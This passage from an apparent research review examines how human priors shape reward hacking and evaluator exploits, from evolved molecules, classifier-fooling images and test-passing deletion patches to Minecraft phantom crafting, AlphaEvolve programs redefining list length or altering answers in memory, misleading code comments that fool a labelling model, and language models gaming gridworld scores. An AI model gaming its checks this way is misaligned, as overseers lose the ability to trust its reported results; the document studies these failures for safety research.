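The learning program had no such associations, and three of the four changes made no significant difference to it. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which processes matching patches of an image the same way wherever they appear. So even a program that starts with no human data can have a useful prior built in. The program's averages cover only runs that finished the game.

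These results all concern speed, but a smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing exploits. It used a simple game with a robot and a princess, and invisible rewards in empty parts of the screen. The 30 human players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

Whether the hidden rewards count as an exploit depends on what the designer of such a game wants. If the goal is to reach the princess, people's priors kept them on the intended task but lowered their score. That fits the steering view, but there was almost no selection pressure, because the rewards were invisible and a player who went straight to the princess never learned that wandering earned more reward. A search that played the game thousands of times and kept its best runs would have found the rewards,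 whatever prior it started with.

### Molecules that score well but may be useless

Drug designers have long used genetic algorithms, a common type of evolutionary algorithm, to look for molecules with particular properties. *GuacaMol* (Brown, Fiscato and colleagues, 2018) compared genetic algorithms with neural networks on 20 tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. Each task was to find molecules that were similar to a known drug, had a given chemical formula, or had a given combination of properties.

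The best genetic algorithm, Graph GA, represented molecules as graphs of atoms and bonds, swapped pieces between them, and made small random changes. The best neural network was an LSTM, a small language model that wrote molecules as strings of characters. It had learned from ChEMBL, a database of molecules that chemists have made and tested, and the researchers then trained it further on each objective. A second genetic algorithm evolved strings. The baseline was the highest-scoring molecules already in ChEMBL.

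Brown and colleagues then ran the top 100 molecules from each task through quality filters that were not used in the scoring. The filters are lists of chemical patterns that researchers had compiled to keep unsuitable compounds, such as unstable or reactive ones, out of laboratory screening collections.

| Method | Total score (out of 20) | Top molecules that passed the filters |
|---|---|---|
| Graph GA | 17.98 | 40% |
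| Language model | 17.34 | 77% |
| Genetic algorithm on strings | 14.40 | 36% |
| Best molecules in the database | 12.14 | 77% |

The top two methods, the genetic algorithm and the language model, had similar scores, so this is a fairly good comparison for judging exploits. The genetic algorithm scored about 4% higher, but 60% of its molecules failed the filters, compared with 23% of the language model's. The best molecules in the database failed as often as the language model's, so by this measure optimization did not make the model's output worse than known molecules. Brown and colleagues think the model used what it had learned about ordinary molecules when searching for high scores.

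Brown and colleagues say that a molecule that fails the filters is probably bad, but one that passes may be bad too, because the filters' lists are incomplete. The language model clearly produced fewer molecules with known faults, but it may also have produced some with subtler faults that the filters couldn't detect.

More than half of the language model's deficit came from one task, which asked for a molecule with the same atoms as the diabetes drug sitagliptin and similar values for two physical properties, but a structure as different as possible. Graph GA scored 0.891, while the language model scored 0.545, barely above the 0.509 of the best molecule in the database. A prior learned from known molecules is little help when the objective rewards something that no known molecule comes close to. Brown and colleagues report the filter results only for all tasks together, so we can't tell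 whether Graph GA's answers to this task were useful chemistry or nonsense.

A later benchmark shows the same pattern more strongly. *Genetic algorithms are strong baselines for molecule generation* (Tripp and Hernández-Lobato, 2023) tested a version of Graph GA on 23 tasks, with a limit of 10,000 scored molecules per task. This version produced five molecules per generation instead of about 100, which allowed many more generations. It scored 14.708 in total, ahead of REINVENT, the best learned method in the original benchmark, at 14.196. On the sitagliptin task, the genetic algorithm scored 0.582 and REINVENT scored 0.021. Without that task, REINVENT would have been slightly ahead.

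Tripp and Hernández-Lobato don't think their algorithm is especially good. They suspect the original benchmark used poorly tuned versions of the older genetic algorithms. A setting such as generation size can therefore change the score by a few per cent, and the gap between 40% and 77% on the filters matters more than the gap in score when comparing the methods.

They also point out that genetic algorithms for molecules modify known molecules, so these searches start from human data too. The language model adds a human prior over the changes themselves. Graph GA can begin with a sensible molecule and then alter it in ways that no chemist would consider, and the score doesn't penalize it for doing so.

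### Can anyone make them?

A more practical test of a proposed drug is whether a chemist could make it. Gao and Coley (2020), in *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models*, checked this with ASKCOS, a program that works backwards from a molecule through known types of reaction. They counted a molecule as synthesizable if the program found a route within a minute from chemicals that cost no more than $100 a gram.

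They first tested existing collections of molecules. ASKCOS found routes for 68.3% of a sample from ChEMBL and 89.8% of one from MOSES, a filtered collection of small drug-like molecules. It found routes for only 3.5% of a sample from GDB17, a computer-generated list of possible small molecules. GDB17 roughly represents what a search would propose if it followed the rules of chemical bonding but had no information about what chemists make. Most of ChEMBL's molecules already exist, so even an unselected sample from a model that imitated ChEMBL well would be far more practical.

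Gao and Coley confirmed this for neural networks that only imitated their training data. The share of synthesizable molecules was about the same in the networks' output as in the data. They then optimized molecules on the GuacaMol objectives, using the language model and two genetic algorithms that Brown and colleagues had used. The table gives the share of synthesizable molecules among the top 100 for the harder objectives, with all three methods combined.

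| Starting data | In the data itself | After optimization | After optimization with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL | 68.3% | 30.2% | 80.2% |
| MOSES | 89.8% | 32.7% | 77.2% |

Selection on the score almost erased the advantage of the better starting data. MOSES began more than 21 percentage points ahead of ChEMBL and finished 2.5 points ahead. These figures combine methods that performed differently. Gao and Coley report that the genetic algorithms were the most likely to propose molecules that nobody could make. On several tasks, few or none of the top 100 were synthesizable, and a chemist would have rejected some of the structures at a glance.

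The last column shows what happened when human knowledge was put into the evaluator instead. Gao and Coley multiplied each objective by a score that falls when a molecule contains fragments that are rare in PubChem, a large public database of chemicals. This simple penalty raised the share of synthesizable molecules well above what better starting data had achieved. On some tasks it lowered the top molecule's score by more than 0.2 points out of 1, but they argue that a computed score is useless if nobody can make the molecule and test it. In some cases, the penalty even raised the score of the best synthesizable molecule, because it steered the search away from molecules that can't be made.

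ASKCOS makes mistakes in both directions, so these percentages are estimates. Even so, a human prior seems to protect better if it acts throughout the search, like a penalty on every candidate scored, than if it affects only the first candidates, like a good starting pool.

### Pictures that fool a classifier

With image classifiers, anyone can see whether a high-scoring solution is the intended one. A classifier assigns a picture a confidence for each possible label. If a search maximises the confidence for "starfish", the resulting picture should look like a starfish. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, hoped such a search would produce recognisable pictures, but the results were mostly unrecognisable.

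Their classifier was AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The search used MAP-Elites, the algorithm behind the elbow-walking robot. At each step it picked a picture at random, mutated it and ran the classifier on the result. The new picture replaced the current best picture for any class in which it scored higher.

One set of runs started from random noise and directly mutated the three colour values of each pixel. Each picture had almost 200,000 such values. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over all classes was 21.59%, but for 45 classes the search had found pictures that looked like television static and that the classifier labelled with at least 99% confidence.

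In another set of runs, a small evolved network calculated each pixel's colour from its position. One mutation could change a whole pattern, and the network could easily produce symmetry and repetition. After only 5,000 generations, the classifier's median confidence in these images was 88.11%, close to that for real photographs. The pictures still didn't look like the objects, though they often had some of the right features. The "baseball", for example, had red stitching on a white background. Someone who knew the label could often see what the classifier had responded to, but would not have guessed the label from the picture.

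The second encoding is a better prior for pictures, because real objects also have regular patterns, but its designers wrote it by hand instead of learning it from photographs. It made the search much better at fooling the classifier. The pictures also became slightly more meaningful, since they contained fragments of the intended object. A prior that captures only part of what people want can therefore raise the score a lot without producing the intended result.

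On the website Picbreeder, where visitors chose which pictures would become parents, the same kind of encoding produced images that people could recognise. Changing the evaluator from a classifier to a person was enough to produce recognisable images with the same prior.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune also followed the classifier's gradient, adjusting the pixels to raise its confidence. This produced mostly unrecognisable pictures that the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence, so blind mutation did not cause the problem. When they added a simple penalty on the pixel values, the pictures became more recognisable and the confidence fell slightly.

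A learned prior made a larger difference. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*, used a second network, a generator, that other researchers had trained to turn a short code into a realistic image. The search changed the code and left the generator and the classifier fixed. If G(y) is the image that the generator makes from code *y*, and Φ(x) is the response of the chosen neuron to image *x*, the search maximised

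Φ(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

The second term, with λ = 0.005, discouraged extreme codes. The researchers also kept each number in the code within a range based on its values for real images. The search could reach only images that the generator could produce. The results include recognisable table lamps, lipsticks and birds, and the researchers say the images "look almost real".

Even with the generator, the classifier still determined much of what appeared in the pictures, and a strange objective could lead to strange pictures. The researchers trained new classifiers in which half of the classes contained altered photographs, such as pictures cut into quarters and rearranged. With the same generator, the search then produced cut-up objects for the altered classes and mostly whole ones for the normal classes.

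A realistic picture can also make a flaw in the evaluator harder to notice. The images for "lawn mower" included grass, which suggests that the neuron responds partly to the lawn. A person can tell at once that something is wrong with an image of static, but a mower on grass looks fine even if the grass accounts for some of the score.

The two image studies are not exactly comparable. The earlier one mostly maximised the classifier's final confidence, while the later one maximised the raw activation of a neuron, so their scores are on different scales. The later study also used the search settings that gave the best-looking images, as judged by the researchers themselves, and did not test whether other people recognised the objects. It found no correlation between a neuron's activation and how recognisable its picture was. The generator seems to have removed the meaningless exploits, but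 the studies don't show how much it lowered the score.

The earlier study also tried to repair the evaluator by adding a class for fooling images, retraining the classifier and repeating the evolution. AlexNet's median confidence in the new images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained classifier put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images into a fooling class, because it had learned to detect images made with the same encoding as the fooling images, whether or not they were exploits. Fifteen rounds of retraining didn't help a smaller classifier of handwritten digits. Repairs of this kind depend on which exploits the search has already found, and hence on its prior, so they may not protect against a search with a different prior.

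### Patches that delete the problem

GenProg, an evolutionary system for repairing software, changes a faulty program at random and scores each version by how many tests it passes. In 2012 its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) checked all 414 reported patches (changes to the code) and found that five were correct, fixing two of the bugs.

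When Qi and colleagues compared the patched programs' outputs with the correct ones, 304 of the 414 patches gave a wrong output on at least one test. The evaluator had accepted them because it often checked only whether a program reported an error when it finished. For the programming language PHP, the test script ran on the patched version of PHP, so a bad patch could crash the script, and the scoring program counted some crashes as success.

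That left 110 patches that really passed. Of these, 104 were equivalent to deleting some of the program's functionality, for example by removing a line or making a routine stop early. Typically, one test exposed a bug in a feature that no other test used, and removing the feature made that test pass. In one case, GenProg removed a faulty check for numbers too large to store, which reopened a security hole that would let an attacker run their own code.

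Blind search finds deletions easily because one random change can delete code, while a correct repair often needs new logic. Of the 44 passing patches from RSRepair, a similar system that searched at random without evolution, 37 also amounted to deletions. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that could do almost nothing except remove functions. It found passing patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for three, slightly better than GenProg on both counts.

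The researchers also repaired the scoring programs, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests for those, it produced none. The better evaluator removed the exploits, but GenProg found no correct patches to replace them, partly because its search space contained few. Test scores also gave it little guidance, since most of the faulty programs failed only one test, and a version close to a correct repair scored no higher than the original.

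People did not reliably notice the problem either. An earlier study asked developers to work with some of GenProg's patches and concluded that they could maintain these as accurately as human-written ones, with less effort. Qi and colleagues point out that nothing in the study suggests any of the developers realised the patches were wrong. The patches may have taken less effort because code with a feature missing can be easier to understand.

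### A prior learned from human patches

Prophet, a repair system from 2016, is the cleanest test of a learned prior in this group. In *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code*, Long and Rinard collected 777 successful human patches from eight open-source projects. They trained a simple statistical model to estimate how likely a patch is to be correct, using features such as the kind of change and how the patch uses variables from the surrounding code. When they tested the system on a project, they left that project's patches out of the training data.

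Prophet generates a large set of possible patches, ranks them with the model and tries them in that order. The researchers compared this with other ways of ordering the same set, using the same tests, so only the prior changed. The set contained a correct patch for 19 of the 69 real bugs they used.

| How the system ordered the patches | Bugs for which the first passing patch was correct | Average position of the first correct patch |
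|---|---|---|
| Learned from human patches | 15 | Top 11.5% |
| Hand-written rules | 11 | Top 17.5% |
| By likely location of the bug | 8 | Top 20.7% |
| Random | 7 | Top 41.8% |

For five of the 19 bugs, every passing patch was correct, so the order mattered only if the system ran out of time. On the other 14, the learned order put a correct patch first for ten bugs, the hand-written rules for six, and the order based on location for three. In one extreme case, only one of the 1,423 patches that passed the tests was correct, and the learned order reached it first.

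The prior was so effective here partly because a correct patch and an exploit that both pass every test get the same score. The extra reward Δr in the odds formula is then zero, so the odds depend only on the prior. The sitagliptin task was a much harder test of human priors because strange molecules could score higher than familiar ones.

A bug in PHP shows how the model used human coding habits. The program sometimes gave an error message when it shouldn't have. The correct patch skipped the message and let the rest of the routine run. A wrong patch exited the routine early, which removed the message but also kept the routine from storing its result. Both patches passed the test because it didn't check the result. The model ranked the correct patch higher because people rarely insert an early exit just before code that assigns a value.

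The same habits can count against a correct solution. One of the benchmark's tasks deliberately removed support for dates with two-digit years, so the right answer was to delete a block of code. GenProg and Kali found this deletion. Prophet's set of patches included it too, but the model ranked it low because human patches seldom only remove code.

Prophet still produced many exploits. It found a passing patch for 39 of the 69 bugs, but its first passing patch was wrong for 24 of them. For 20 of those 24, the set of candidate patches contained no correct one, so no ordering could have helped. GenProg found passing patches for only 16 bugs, and 15 of those were wrong. Prophet therefore had a lower error rate (62% compared with 94%) but produced wrong patches for more bugs, which shows that a more capable search can be more reliable on average and still produce more exploits in total.

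Part of the improvement over GenProg came from having better patches to choose from. GenProg correctly repaired one of the 69 bugs. Ordering Prophet's patches at random put a correct one first for seven bugs, and ordering them with the learned prior raised that to 15.

The prior probably also changed what the wrong patches looked like. Because the model ranks deletions low, its wrong patches should resemble ordinary edits more often than GenProg's did, which would make them harder for a reviewer to spot. Long and Rinard judged patches only as correct or incorrect, so their results can't confirm this.

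Prophet's error rate is a poor guide to that of current coding models. Prophet learned from fewer than 800 patches and could only rank edits to the faulty program, of kinds its designers had chosen. A language model writes its own patches and can also edit the test files if it has access to them.

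## Which exploits do human priors bring within reach?

An agent that plays a whole game or writes whole programs has much more freedom than Prophet had, and its human prior may help it find loopholes as well as solutions. The usual argument for expecting this is about capability.

### The capability argument

If stronger searches find flaws that weaker ones miss, a flaw that did no harm for years can start to matter when someone improves the algorithm without changing the evaluator. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that designers must get better at specifying tasks as fast as agents get better at finding new solutions.

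The argument applies best to flaws that are harder to exploit than the task is to do. In one example, a robot arm had to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and the reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block over instead. Flipping is easier than stacking, so a clumsy agent will probably discover it first. A more capable agent can manage difficult exploits, but it can also manage honest solutions that a weak agent can't.

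Krakovna and colleagues also argue that exploits of simulator bugs matter outside simulators, because such a bug is one example of a false assumption that the designer never thought to check. They imagine a traffic-control system whose designers unknowingly assume that the routing infrastructure has no security holes. A search would need extraordinary luck or some knowledge of software to find such a hole, and a model trained on human code has that knowledge.

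Dharna and colleagues make two claims when they write that pretrained models "supercharge" old failures, and each needs different evidence. The first is that human knowledge makes an agent competent enough to reach situations where unusual exploits are possible. The second is that the targets of the exploits change.

They support this with six stories. In one, which they acknowledge involved no exploit, the model Claude 3 Opus remarked that an out-of-place sentence about pizza toppings might be a test. The other five show that exploits still occur in systems built on human data but, like the evolutionary anecdotes, don't show how often.

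### Phantom crafting in Minecraft

The best test of the first claim comes from Minecraft, where researchers trained two agents that differed mainly in how their human prior was weighted. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) taught a network to play with a mouse and keyboard, as people do. They gathered about 70,000 hours of suitable online videos, but a video doesn't record which keys the player pressed, so they also hired people to play and logged their inputs. They trained one network on 1,962 hours of these recordings to infer the inputs from the video, then used it to label the online videos. A second network, the foundation model, learned from the labelled videos to predict what a human player would do next.

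The researchers made an "early-game model" by training the foundation model further on a subset of the same videos. They chose videos with phrases such as "new world" in their descriptions, to focus on the first minutes of a game. The extra training produced no new behaviours, but the model made 2.5 times as many crafting tables, the workbenches needed to make most tools. It still made only about one every two hours, while the hired players made more than five an hour.

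Reinforcement learning then trained the agents to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, with points for each item along the way. A crafting table was worth 1 point, and the items that normally follow it, up to and including an iron pickaxe, were together worth another 20. A KL penalty, which weakened over time, kept each pretrained agent close to its own starting model.

| Starting point | Final reward | What the agent learned | Phantom crafting |
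|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost none | Never gathered logs reliably | Not reported |
| Foundation model | About 13 | Reached iron ore and furnaces, but never smelted iron | Yes |
| Early-game model | 25 | Made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games | No |

The rewards and skills come from Baker and colleagues. The last column comes from Dharna and colleagues, who describe an exploit in Minecraft's recipe book. If a player clicks on an item and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without being crafted. The player uses up no materials and can't use the item, but the reward program still counted it. The agent that started from the foundation model learned this trick, but the one that started from the early-game model did not.

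This is close to a controlled test of a prior because the two agents had the same game, reward and training settings. The early-game videos were already part of the foundation model's data, so the second model wasn't trained on any new footage. The extra training only made some human behaviour more likely, including ordinary crafting. In the odds formula, it raised the probability of the intended solution.

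Dharna and colleagues suggest why this was enough. A phantom table earns the same point as a real one, but an agent can't use it to make a pickaxe and so misses the later rewards. Training steers an agent away from the trick if it makes real tables often enough to discover those rewards, but otherwise gives it no reason to prefer a real table. Over a whole game, making real tables scored higher than using the exploit, so the more capable agent used the exploit less.

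The agent with random weights had no human prior and achieved almost nothing. Collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, which random play would manage about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. A broad human prior gave the agent enough skill to find the exploit, and with a prior concentrated on the right behaviour, it progressed beyond the exploit. If other tasks follow this pattern, adding human knowledge could first increase exploitation and then reduce it.

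The early-game model was better at the game from the start, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the videos' content from the effect of general competence. The KL penalty also kept each agent close to a different model. The explanation is the researchers' hypothesis. A stronger test would vary the amount of early-game training and count the phantom items.

The two accounts also don't fully agree. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers suspected phantom crafting was the main reason the agent failed to learn even what it needed to make a pickaxe. But Baker and colleagues report that the agent trained from the foundation model mined iron ore, which requires a real stone pickaxe. They attribute its later failure to the model's very low initial chance of smelting iron. Perhaps the agent made real pickaxes but phantom furnaces, which couldn't smelt anything. The two accounts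 might also describe different runs.

### Dreaming of the Oracle in NetHack

In Minecraft, the human prior was in the agent. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, put it in the reward instead. NetHack describes events in short messages such as "The door opens." The researchers showed pairs of these messages to Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and asked which one looked more like progress. A small network learned to turn the model's preferences into a reward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner was trained on the sum

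r = α₁ × r_progress + α₂ × r_task

where the α's are weights. In the hardest task, r_task was 50 points for standing next to the Oracle, who lives more than five levels down.

The agent succeeded in about 30% of games according to Klissarov and colleagues, or 40% according to Dharna and colleagues. But it almost never left the first level, because it was using the hallucination exploit. This took some skill, since the agent had to survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, then kill it and eat the corpse. It then had to leave the next monster alone, even if attacked, until that monster happened to look like the Oracle.

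The earlier algorithms that missed this exploit also missed the intended solution. Klissarov and colleagues tried an agent with only the task reward and agents with three standard bonuses for novelty, and none made meaningful progress. Another version removed the language model's preferences by giving every message the same bonus but kept the rest of the method, and it also made no meaningful progress. This is good evidence that the language model's preference for signs of progress brought the exploit within reach.

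A sense of progress less obviously explains why the agent ate mold. Many of the messages that the learned reward valued most are about opening doors or killing monsters, but two offer the player a corpse to eat. The agent may therefore have earned points for several steps of the exploit before it saw a false Oracle, much as Layzell's circuits earned points for amplifying noise. Klissarov and colleagues did not test this explanation.

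The same source of knowledge also made the intended solution reachable. When the researchers reworded the instructions to the language model without changing their meaning much, the agent learned to go down through the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. In another experiment, which counted a success only if the agent was not hallucinating, the agent still found the Oracle in some games, though less often. Because a small change in wording determined which solution the agent learned, knowing that the reward contained human common sense was not enough to predict the outcome.

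One result from the same study supports the steering view. NetHack players begin with a pet, and killing it raises the score. An agent trained on the score killed its pet 99.4% of the time. An agent trained only on the language model's preferences killed it about a third of the time, although this varied a lot, and still scored higher. Most people would not kill the pet, and the agent picked up some of that reluctance from the language model's human prior, without any instruction about pets.

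### When a language model writes the program

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve give a language model more direct control, because it writes the programs that the evaluator runs. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, described several exploits to Dharna and colleagues. Some programs changed their input data or global variables. Others returned complex numbers where the scoring code was written for real ones, or lists of identical values that it handled badly. Some relied on guesses, based on names, about what functions a software library contained. In the most elaborate case, the system found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to one that was easier to match.

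In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months. Bäuerle and colleagues call exploits frequent but give no rate. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluation function, so its programs exploited the function through what they passed to it. One program defined a new type of list that redefined "length", so the evaluator no longer measured what its author intended. A language model checked each experiment for known loopholes before it started and caught many common ones, but others appeared during the runs.

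Other exploits that AlphaEvolve found resemble those of the old simulator bugs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mentions evaluators that approximated a global condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, with a discrete version. If an evaluator checks a function at a thousand points, the function can drop below zero between them. Sims's simulator had the same sort of error, because it treated continuous motion as a series of steps. A system with a rich human prior can still use low-level exploits when the evaluator allows them.

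Random program mutation could probably have found some of these exploits. The estimates below assume random edits to ordinary Python programs.

| Exploit | Could random edits reach it? |
|---|---|
| Returning a list of identical values | Easily, since one constant is enough |
| Returning a complex number | Easily, for example by raising a negative number to a fractional power |
| Violating a condition between the points checked | Often, by adjusting numbers |
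| Changing input data or a global variable | Sometimes, if the program already contains similar code |
| Calling a library function after guessing its name | Very unlikely |
| Defining a list with a false length | Very unlikely |
| Finding and changing the answer in memory | Very unlikely |

Suppose the false list takes 20 words or symbols to write, with 50 choices for each. Random writing would get them all right about once in 10³⁴ attempts, and selection couldn't help, because half of a definition usually produces an error. A language model has been trained on many such definitions and can write one in a single step. GenProg's blind edits, by contrast, mostly passed tests by removing functionality.

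Bäuerle and colleagues attribute the ingenuity of AlphaEvolve's exploits to the language model that writes its mutations, which is plausible, but they were studying mathematicians at work and did not compare kinds of mutation. Novikov suggests a second cause: he thinks searches over executable code are probably more prone to exploits than searches over more restricted objects. Dharna and colleagues note that older genetic programming mostly evolved very simple programs. No prior can produce a program that redefines a list if the programming language has only arithmetic. The evidence lacks a baseline in which random mutation edits the same Python programs, with the same evaluator and number of trials.

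Some loopholes can't be traced to a programming error. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) describes a search for bijections, rules that pair each member of one set with exactly one member of another. Mathematicians value such a rule because it can explain why two sets are the same size. OpenEvolve, a system similar to AlphaEvolve, wrote programs that listed every object in both sets and paired the first with the first, the second with the second, and so on. This pairing was correct but didn't explain why the sets were the same size.

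The researchers stopped the exploit by telling the model not to list all the objects and asking a second language model to look for cheating. But on another problem, the system used breadth-first search, which checks possibilities in order, to find a partner for each object. The program scored almost perfectly, though a mathematician would have rejected it at once. In this case the exploit came from the prior, because brute-force search is a textbook technique that competent programmers use routinely.

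### Labels and judges as targets

ACES provides the best support for Dharna and colleagues' second claim, that the targets have changed. In this system, one language model writes programming puzzles and another labels the skills each puzzle needs, with the aim of filling a collection with every combination of ten skills. In one experiment, which started from only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that described its simple code as requiring skills such as tree traversal or string manipulation. The second model copied these descriptions into its labels, and the collection filled up with mislabelled puzzles. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code.

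Blind search would almost never produce a sentence that misdescribes a program, so this exploit depended on a human prior in the writer. It also depended on one in the labeller, because a program that counted loops and function calls would have ignored the comments. People now build evaluators from language models, which misleading text can fool. Some of the change in targets therefore comes from new evaluators rather than from changes in the searches.

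Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search for prompts that make a chatbot respond unsafely, also exploited its judge. It found prompts so unlike normal text that the judge mistook safe responses for unsafe ones. This exploit seems closer to the static that AlexNet labelled as a familiar object than to a persuasive lie. A language-model judge can be vulnerable to both, so replacing a simulator with one adds semantic exploits without removing low-level ones.

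Pretraining can also make an exploit more readable. When a team at OpenAI trained a GPT model too hard on a score for positive sentiment, every story it wrote turned into a wedding party, in fluent English and with mostly sensible transitions. A search without a human prior might have produced meaningless strings that scored well, as GRPO sometimes did in the conciseness experiment. A fluent wedding scene is harder to recognise as a failure from one story, but it is obvious after a few.

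A human prior isn't necessary for fooling a judge, though. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand that began by moving at random. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one in which the hand seemed closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. It had no information about cameras or people, but trial and error was enough because its reward depended on what people saw. The researchers added visual cues to help the judges see depth.

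### Looking for bugs on purpose

Software testers search for flaws deliberately, and their tools offer another comparison between blind search and human priors. A coverage-guided fuzzer has no model of what its input files mean. It starts with a few sample files, changes some of their bytes at random and feeds the results to a program, recording which parts of the code each file causes to run. It keeps files that reach new code and mutates them further, and it reports files that crash the program.

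Fuzzers depend on intermediate steps, as evolution did with the radio. Suppose a flaw is hidden behind a check for one particular four-byte value. If the program compares all four bytes at once, a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion attempts. If it compares them one at a time and each correct byte leads to new code, the fuzzer can keep its progress. It then needs about 256 attempts per byte, or roughly 1,000 in all, assuming each mutation changes the right byte.

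A language model that reads the code can find the required value and supply it. It may also detect a flaw that never causes a crash, such as an online shop accepting the same voucher twice, because it can compare what the code does with how a shop should work. A fuzzer would miss that flaw unless someone had written a check for it. But a model can miss an error that depends on exact numbers, and it can report flaws that don't exist, whereas a fuzzer's crash can be reproduced by running the same file again.

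The number of bugs that fuzzers and language models each find in practice is a poor measure of what they can find. Developers have fuzzed many popular programs for years and fixed the bugs they found, so a language model tested on those programs will mostly find bugs that fuzzers miss. A fair comparison would use new software with known flaws, give both tools the same amount of computing, and count memory errors and logical errors separately. It would also have to account for the work people do to prepare a program for fuzzing, because a good set of starting files and checks gives the fuzzer a partly human prior.

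In *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) built TITAN, an agent that uses a language model to play online role-playing games and report bugs. They compared it on 20 tasks from two large commercial games with alternatives including Wuji, which uses deep reinforcement learning, and ReAct, a simpler language-model agent.

| | TITAN | Best result from other automated methods |
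|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 95% | 82% |
| Bugs found | 15 | 9 |

Four of TITAN's bugs were previously unknown. Some involved game logic or interactions that hung, which an agent can reach only by getting far enough into a task. This fits the idea that more competent agents find more flaws, as in NetHack.

But TITAN differed from the agents it was compared with in much more than its prior. Experts had given it rules for describing the game and choosing actions, and it could look up the game's documentation. At each step it received a shortlist of about five sensible actions. It also used language models to decide what counted as a bug, so it may have recognised problems that another agent would have encountered but not reported. The whole system worked well, but we can't tell from these results how much of its advantage came from a human prior over actions.

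TITAN's design may also hide some exploits. It reduces quantities such as a character's health to "high", "medium" or "low" to keep descriptions short, which makes the agent less likely to find a bug that occurs at exactly one value. Human testers have a similar bias. Wang and colleagues note that they tend to follow "happy paths", the routes the designers expected, and miss unusual cases. TITAN records what it has covered and tries to balance finishing tasks with exploring, so it was partly built to resist the habits that a human prior encourages.

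### What makes an exploit subtle?

People who expect capable systems to find subtler exploits may mean that the exploits will be rarer, more abstract or harder to detect, and these properties don't always occur together.

How rare an exploit is depends on the kind of search. The false Oracle was so rare for agents without the language model's reward that none of them learned to find it, but Motif's agent found it in about a third of its games. Random mutation has practically no chance of producing a program with a false list length, which a language model can write in a few lines of routine code. These cases support the claim that human priors make some formerly rare exploits common, but they are weaker evidence on whether pretrained systems find exploits that are rare for every kind of search.

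The evidence is stronger for more abstract exploits. False labels, redefined lists and brute-force bijections all depend on what code or words mean, and blind search would have had great difficulty producing most of them. But the evaluators also changed, and the robot hand fooled human judges without any pretraining. A human prior widens the range of semantic exploits a search can produce, and the evaluator determines which of them are rewarded.

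There is little evidence that human priors make exploits harder to detect. One of the best-hidden exploits that Dharna and colleagues describe came from CycleGAN, a pair of image networks with no training on language. They were trained to turn aerial photographs into maps and then recover the photographs. A map omits most of a photograph's detail, so the networks encoded the missing detail in the map as a faint, nearly invisible pattern. Black dots on a white roof reappeared in the recovered photograph, although the map showed only plain grey there. By contrast, anyone who reads the code can see the false comments in ACES, and the developers of The AI Scientist, an automated research system, found its attempts to extend its own time limit easy to spot.

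An exploit in a readable program is easy to see only if someone reads the program, and AlphaEvolve can produce tens of thousands of programs in a single run. One mathematician in the AlphaEvolve study reported that experiments that seemed to be going well often turned out to be cheating. Like the evolutionary anecdotes, these reports are biased toward exploits that somebody noticed.

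## How often do current models take an exploit, and what changes the rate?

Measuring how often models take an exploit requires a test with a loophole in every run and a count of the runs, not just a collection of exploits that somebody happened to notice. Several groups built such tests in 2025 and 2026. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) uses the tests closest to the old evolutionary cases, a set of small grid games adapted for language models.

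### Old safety games with new players

The AI Safety Gridworlds are games that researchers designed in 2017 for reinforcement learning programs. An agent moves around a small grid, one square per step, and gains or loses points. Some of the games also keep a score hidden from the agent, which measures what the designers wanted. If the visible score is much higher than the hidden one, the agent may have found an exploit.

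Çağatan and Zhao turned the grids into text and tested four models on 100 games of up to 50 steps. The prompt showed the grid and listed the possible moves but left out the goal and the scoring, so that the models couldn't repeat safe behaviour they had read about. The table gives average scores for two of the models.

| Game | Shortcut on offer | GPT-5-mini, visible / hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, visible / hidden |
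|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | Cross a square that costs visible points only when a supervisor is present | 28.1 / 13.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 |
| Tomato Watering | Use a bucket that makes every plant look watered | 13.3 / 3.4 | 7.8 / 3.8 |
| Boat Race | Step on and off one arrow tile instead of completing laps | 9.4 / 12.7 | 24.1 / 48.4 |

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that models game these scores without any training on them. That seems right for Tomato Watering, where GPT-5-mini's visible score was about four times its hidden one. The other two games are less clear. In Absent Supervisor, all the models preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was there, so they weren't exploiting its absence. They may not have known about the penalty. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini got stuck going back and forth over one tile, even after noting in its reasoning that it had been oscillating. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking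 earned more visible points by completing laps, so going back and forth was a poor strategy even by the flawed score.

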